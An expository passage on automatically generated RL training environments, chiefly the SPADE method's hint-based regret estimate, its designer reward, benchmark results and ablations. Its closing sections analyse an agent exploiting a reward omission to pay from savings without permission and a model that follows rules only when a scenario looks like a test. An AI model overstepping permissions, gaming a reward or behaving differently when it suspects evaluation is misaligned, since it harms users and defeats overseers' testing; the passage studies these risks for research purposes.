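Solve rates can also serve as a reward for a model that writes tasks. *SPADE* reviews several such systems from 2025 and 2026. In one, EvoEnv, a single model writes programs that pose and mark problems, then solves the problems. The model's reward for writing favours a solve rate of 30% and includes terms for validity and novelty. EvoEnv raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average on eight maths, code and science benchmarks from 72.4 to 74.8, but that result doesn't separate the effect of the solve-rate target from the effects of the other terms.

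Absolute Zero Reasoner rewards the task writer with 1 minus the solve rate. If every task has a solution and success earns 1, this reward equals the regret. R-Zero trains a separate task writer to produce questions on which the solver's answers disagree, and its progress levelled off after a few rounds. Measuring disagreement doesn't require an answer key, but ambiguous questions can cause it as easily as difficult ones.

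### Hint-based regret

*SPADE* adds a direct estimate of regret. One language model plays two roles, a designer that writes training environments as code and an agent that learns to act in them:

1. The designer reads a document sampled from a collection of 15,000, along with examples of past environments that had high regret. It then writes a game or a set of simulated tools as a Python program.
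2. Automatic checks discard programs that don't run.
3. In a separate call, the designer sees the program's source code and writes a hint of a few sentences. Its instructions ask for the key insight and forbid giving the exact answer.
4. The agent plays the environment 16 times with the hint and 16 times without it.
5. GRPO updates the one shared network on the results of both roles.

Each program can start from different random seeds, so it defines a family of scenarios, and one hint has to serve for all of them. The regret estimate for environment e is

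r(e) = average return with the hint − average return without it.

Here the agent provides the comparison policy itself by playing with the hint, whereas PAIRED used a second network. In the games, the agent trains on each set of environments for four rounds, or 64 plays per environment without the hint, so the hinted plays add only 25% more plays.

Two logged games illustrate the estimate. In a task about testing an optical fibre, the average return was 0.00 without the hint and 1.00 with it. In a task about tuning audio, a hint that narrowed the range of settings to try raised the average return from 0.30 to 0.65.

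The first three rows of the table show the cases the estimate should separate. The last two show how the hint can distort the estimate.

| Environment | Return without hint | Return with hint | Best return without hint | Estimated regret | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvable so far only with the hint | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Already mastered | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Intractable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
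| Pure guesswork, and the hint gives the answer | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 |
| Solvable, but the hint is useless | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The error in the estimate is the return with the hint minus the best return achievable without it. A hint that reveals hidden information makes the estimate too high, and a weak hint makes it too low. In the last row, the environment looks exactly like an intractable one, so the designer gets no regret reward for it. The robot at the fire door is an example of this if no hint mentions the button.

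A hint could realistically give away the answer, because the hint writer reads the source code and the agent doesn't. According to *SPADE*, the hint for the fibre task supplies the test pattern "almost outright". A small word game that illustrates the program format has the same weakness. The agent gets six guesses at a five-letter word, which the program draws from a list of only four words. A hint containing those four words would guarantee a win. The agent could also learn the list by practice, so the regret is reducible, but memorizing four words teaches it nothing about other games.

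### Assumptions of the equilibrium proof

*SPADE* proves that at equilibrium the agent achieves the best return possible without hints in every valid environment. The proof assumes that a hint always raises the agent to exactly that return, and that a single policy could match the hinted results everywhere without hints.

Under these assumptions, the agent could switch to a policy that is optimal everywhere, so at equilibrium its regret on the designer's choices must be zero. As in the PAIRED game, the agent cannot have positive regret in any other environment, because the designer would have chosen that environment.

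The first assumption excludes both faulty hints in the table. The second excludes irreducible regret, although the instructions for the games require information that the agent can't see at the start. The proof also treats the hint for each environment as fixed, so it doesn't cover a designer that increases its reward by writing more revealing hints.

For the two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the average estimate was below zero for long stretches of training. Noise in small samples or hints that mislead the agent can cause this. Only the 30-billion-parameter model kept a positive average.

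### The reward that trained the designer

In training, the designer's reward combined hint-based regret with a score for difficulty:

0.6 × difficulty score + 0.4 × scaled regret.

The difficulty score is 1 when the agent wins 40% to 60% of its plays without the hint, and it falls linearly to 0 outside that band. For scaled regret, the program sets negative estimates to zero, divides by 0.15 and caps the result at 1. A win rate of 40% to 60% means a learnability of at least 0.24, so more than half of the designer's possible reward is for learnability.

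This changes which environments the designer prefers. If the agent always fails without the hint and always wins with it, regret is as high as possible, but the difficulty score is 0 and the total reward is 0.4. The total is higher, at 0.6, when the agent wins half the time with or without the hint, even though regret is then zero.

Random variation further biases selection towards scenarios of intermediate difficulty. Suppose the agent wins half the time and the hint is useless. In 16 plays with the hint and 16 without, the hinted agent will win at least three more games about 19% of the time. The estimated regret is then at least 0.1875, which is enough for the full regret bonus. Chance differences in the other direction don't cancel this out, because the program sets negative estimates to zero.

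### Results on games and tools

For the games, the designer worked through six skills, such as logical deduction and spatial reasoning. *SPADE* compares the result with two baselines that trained for the same 400 iterations on environments that the designer didn't adapt. One baseline used a pool of environments that the same language model wrote before training. The other, RLVE, used 400 hand-built environments with adjustable difficulty. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks that training didn't include.

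| Model size | Before training | Pool written in advance | RLVE | *SPADE* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 38.9 | 39.9 | 42.5 | 44.1 |
| 8 billion | 49.8 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 55.5 |
| 30 billion | 50.2 | 51.4 | 53.0 | 58.3 |

*SPADE*'s lead over RLVE was 5.3 points at 30 billion parameters, compared with less than 2 for the smaller models. Part of the larger gap arose because RLVE lowered the 30-billion model's scores on two sets of competition maths problems by 4.6 and 3.7 points, while *SPADE* raised them by about 1 point each. At the two smaller sizes, RLVE did better on both sets.

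Roughly four-fifths of the improvement over the untrained model also came from puzzles that resemble the training games. The 30-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 13 points on the four benchmarks made up of procedurally generated puzzles, and by about 3 points on the other four, which are two maths sets, a science test and a programming test.

In the tool experiments, the designer writes a simulated service, such as a bank or a help desk, and three to five user instructions. The agent sees each instruction only after completing the previous one, and earns the reward only if it completes them all. The 30-billion-parameter model's scores rose by 5.7 points on the multi-turn part of BFCL, which tests calling software functions; by 13.9 on ACEBench-Agent, which tests multi-step tasks in simulated services; and by 3.6 on τ²-bench, which tests customer service.

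The model improved most on the benchmark whose structure was closest to the generated environments. These gains are relative to the same model before training. The other systems' scores are published results from different base models and test procedures, and no baseline was trained on a fixed set of tool environments. The tool results therefore don't show how much of the gain comes from adapting the environments.

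### What the ablations isolate

*SPADE* also trained versions of the 30-billion-parameter model with parts of the method removed or replaced, one run for each. Each score comes from the point in training with the best average on the eight benchmarks, which makes all the trained versions look somewhat better than they are.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 58.3 |
| Learning-potential reward for the designer | 55.9 |
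| Two skills instead of six | 53.7 |
| No source documents | 53.5 |
| No memory of past environments | 53.2 |
| Pool written in advance by GPT-5.5 | 53.0 |
| Untrained model | 50.2 |
| No memory and no training of the designer | 40.5 |

The versions without memory differ only in whether the designer was trained, and the one with the trained designer scored 12.7 points higher. This is good evidence that training the designer helped, at least when it had no memory, but it doesn't show that regret was responsible, because the designer was trained on the combined reward.

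The comparison with learning potential doesn't settle this either. Learning potential measures how far the agent's success in an environment is from its recent average for that skill, in either direction. If the average is 50%, an environment that the agent always solves scores as high as one it never solves. Using learning potential as the reward achieved about 70% of the full method's gain. But it replaced both the difficulty score and the regret estimate, so either could explain the remaining 2.4 points. *SPADE* doesn't include a version with only the difficulty score, which would have shown what hints add to selection by solve rate. The two smaller models improved despite long stretches of negative regret estimates, which suggests that much of the benefit doesn't need accurate hints.

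The designer needed the source documents to produce varied tasks. Without them, it at one stage wrote the same rotating-maze task 41 times in a row. Neither part of its reward penalizes repetition, since a task can have high regret and suitable difficulty even if the agent has seen many like it. With the documents, the environments stayed diverse throughout training, even when the designer wasn't trained.

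The trained designer also made its tasks less transparent. In physics tasks, the share of opening descriptions that stated the governing formula fell from 25% to 5%. Over the same run, the share of environments that the agent won between 20% and 80% of the time rose from 16% to 31%, so most still fell outside that range late in training.

### Designing from failures

A count of failures by type can guide training without any estimate of regret. In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model a report on its own mistakes and let it adjust the puzzle generator between rounds of 4,000 training puzzles. In each puzzle, several agents have to cross a grid without colliding or falling into holes. For each grid size from 3 × 3 to 10 × 10, the model chose the share of training puzzles, the density of holes and how often an agent would have to wait for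 another.

The model trained only on puzzles with two agents, and the test puzzles had three, four or five. The table gives the percentage of valid solutions. The fixed settings were a single set drawn at random.

| Agents in the test | Fixed random settings | Settings chosen by the model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40.4% | 51.7% |
| 4 | 26.7% | 33.1% |
| 5 | 15.1% | 18.7% |

The model's choices looked more like selection by learnability than by regret. It assigned only 5% of the training puzzles, and later 3%, to the largest grids, and moved some of the rest to 7 × 7 grids, which were near the limit of what it could solve.

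The results depended heavily on the report's contents. When Chen and colleagues added details of the training algorithm and its settings to the report, valid solutions with three agents fell to 38.8%, below the result for the random settings. An untrained copy of the model also chose worse settings than the trained one, with 45.2% valid solutions.

The comparison has weaknesses, though. One random draw is a poor baseline, as the robot experiments with easier terrain showed. Chen and colleagues also chose the best of six kinds of report by their results on the test puzzles, which probably inflates the gain. Their generator uses a search algorithm that finds the optimal solution to each puzzle, so a later study could compare failure reports with exact regret.

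*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) looks for capabilities that an agent lacks, such as finding the right customer record. A language model compares the agent's successful and failed runs and labels each capability in each run as present, lacking or irrelevant. Among runs where a capability is relevant, the method computes how often it is lacking in failed runs and in successful ones. It keeps the capability if the difference is at least 20 percentage points and the capability is lacking in at least 10% of all failed runs.

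For each capability that passes, a language model writes a training environment where success depends mainly on that capability. The method trains a small add-on to the agent's network in each environment, then trains another component to combine the add-ons. The agent's score rose by 15.3 points to 48.2% on τ²-bench, and by 15 points to 41% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software. Listing the missing capabilities in the prompt gave scores 8.6 and 10 points lower than training on them.

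This approach could help the robot at the fire door in a way that a regret score can't, because it creates an easier scenario in which the robot only has to press the button. But it would create that scenario only if the fire door accounted for at least a tenth of the robot's failures. Kang and colleagues aim to improve average results in a known target environment, and their threshold excludes the rare failures that a worst-case criterion is meant to catch.

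*Dreaming in Code* (February 2026) is closer to SFL because it uses learnability to choose among worlds written as code. It therefore doesn't need hints.

### From capability to safe behaviour

Higher scores on unfamiliar puzzles and tool tasks show that a model's abilities carry over to new situations, but not that it will respect a user's limits there.

One proposal is to broaden alignment training data to cover many kinds of work, users and conflicts between instructions. In the terms of the goal misgeneralization theorems, this adds distinguishing scenarios. Suppose an assistant that handles payments always has permission to use every account during training. "Pay the invoice" and "pay the invoice if authorized" then lead to the same behaviour. Tasks where the assistant lacks permission distinguish the two goals, and selecting by regret could raise their share of training once the generator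 produces some.

The reward has to be correct in those tasks, and automatically written environments have a known weakness here. In one simulated bank from *SPADE*, the user asks the agent to pay an invoice from the current account, but the program checks only that the invoice is paid. An agent that pays from savings gets full reward and has no measured regret. The automatic checks don't catch this kind of omission.

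Selection by regret could teach an agent to exploit such an omission. Suppose the current account is empty and the right response is to ask the user. An agent that asks gets no reward, but with a hint about the savings balance it pays from savings and earns a reward of 1, so its estimated regret is 1. Training would favour this environment until the agent had learnt to use the savings without permission.

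Even with a correct reward, hint-based regret can be too low, because a hint adds information but may not change what the agent is trying to do. The corner-seeking mouse already saw the cheese, so telling it where the cheese was would have made no difference. Its hint-based regret would have been zero even though its true regret was close to 1. The same could happen with a model that knows it lacks permission to pay and pays anyway. A language model might respond to a hint that restates the rule, but then the estimate depends on how well it follows reminders. An agent that ignores them would get the same estimate as one facing an impossible task.

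Adversarial safety training does not use hints. People or programs search for inputs that make a model behave badly, and developers then train it on better responses. If a fully acceptable response is always available, the best possible return is the same for every input, so the inputs with the lowest return also have the highest regret. This no longer holds when ordinary requests are included, because some of them allow a more useful answer than others. Ordinary requests are still necessary, because a model that refuses everything could have no regret on the harmful inputs but high regret on the rest.

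### Models that recognize training

A model might also learn to behave well only when a situation looks like training or a test. The goals "follow the rules" and "follow the rules when this looks like a test" require the same actions in every scenario that looks like a test. If every training scenario looks like a test, none of them distinguishes the two goals, so selecting by regret can't help, just as it couldn't when the cheese was always in the corner.

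Generated scenarios can share such signs even when their subjects vary widely. Every game in *SPADE* opens with the same words, "You are playing a language game. Make valid actions to win." They identify the task as a training game, whether it concerns gas pressure or a family quarrel over a car. This does little harm when the aim is to improve puzzle-solving, but an agent that learns a safety rule only in games that open this way might not follow the rule elsewhere.

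Designers can remove obvious signs that a scenario is artificial, mix in records of real use with private details taken out, and test for signs they missed. *SPADE* trained a simple classifier to tell early environments from late ones by their text, and it did little better than chance. The same method could compare generated safety scenarios with real requests. If the classifier separates them easily, the model probably can too, but even if the classifier fails, the model may still notice something subtler, such as a customer whose story is too tidy or a database with only six records.
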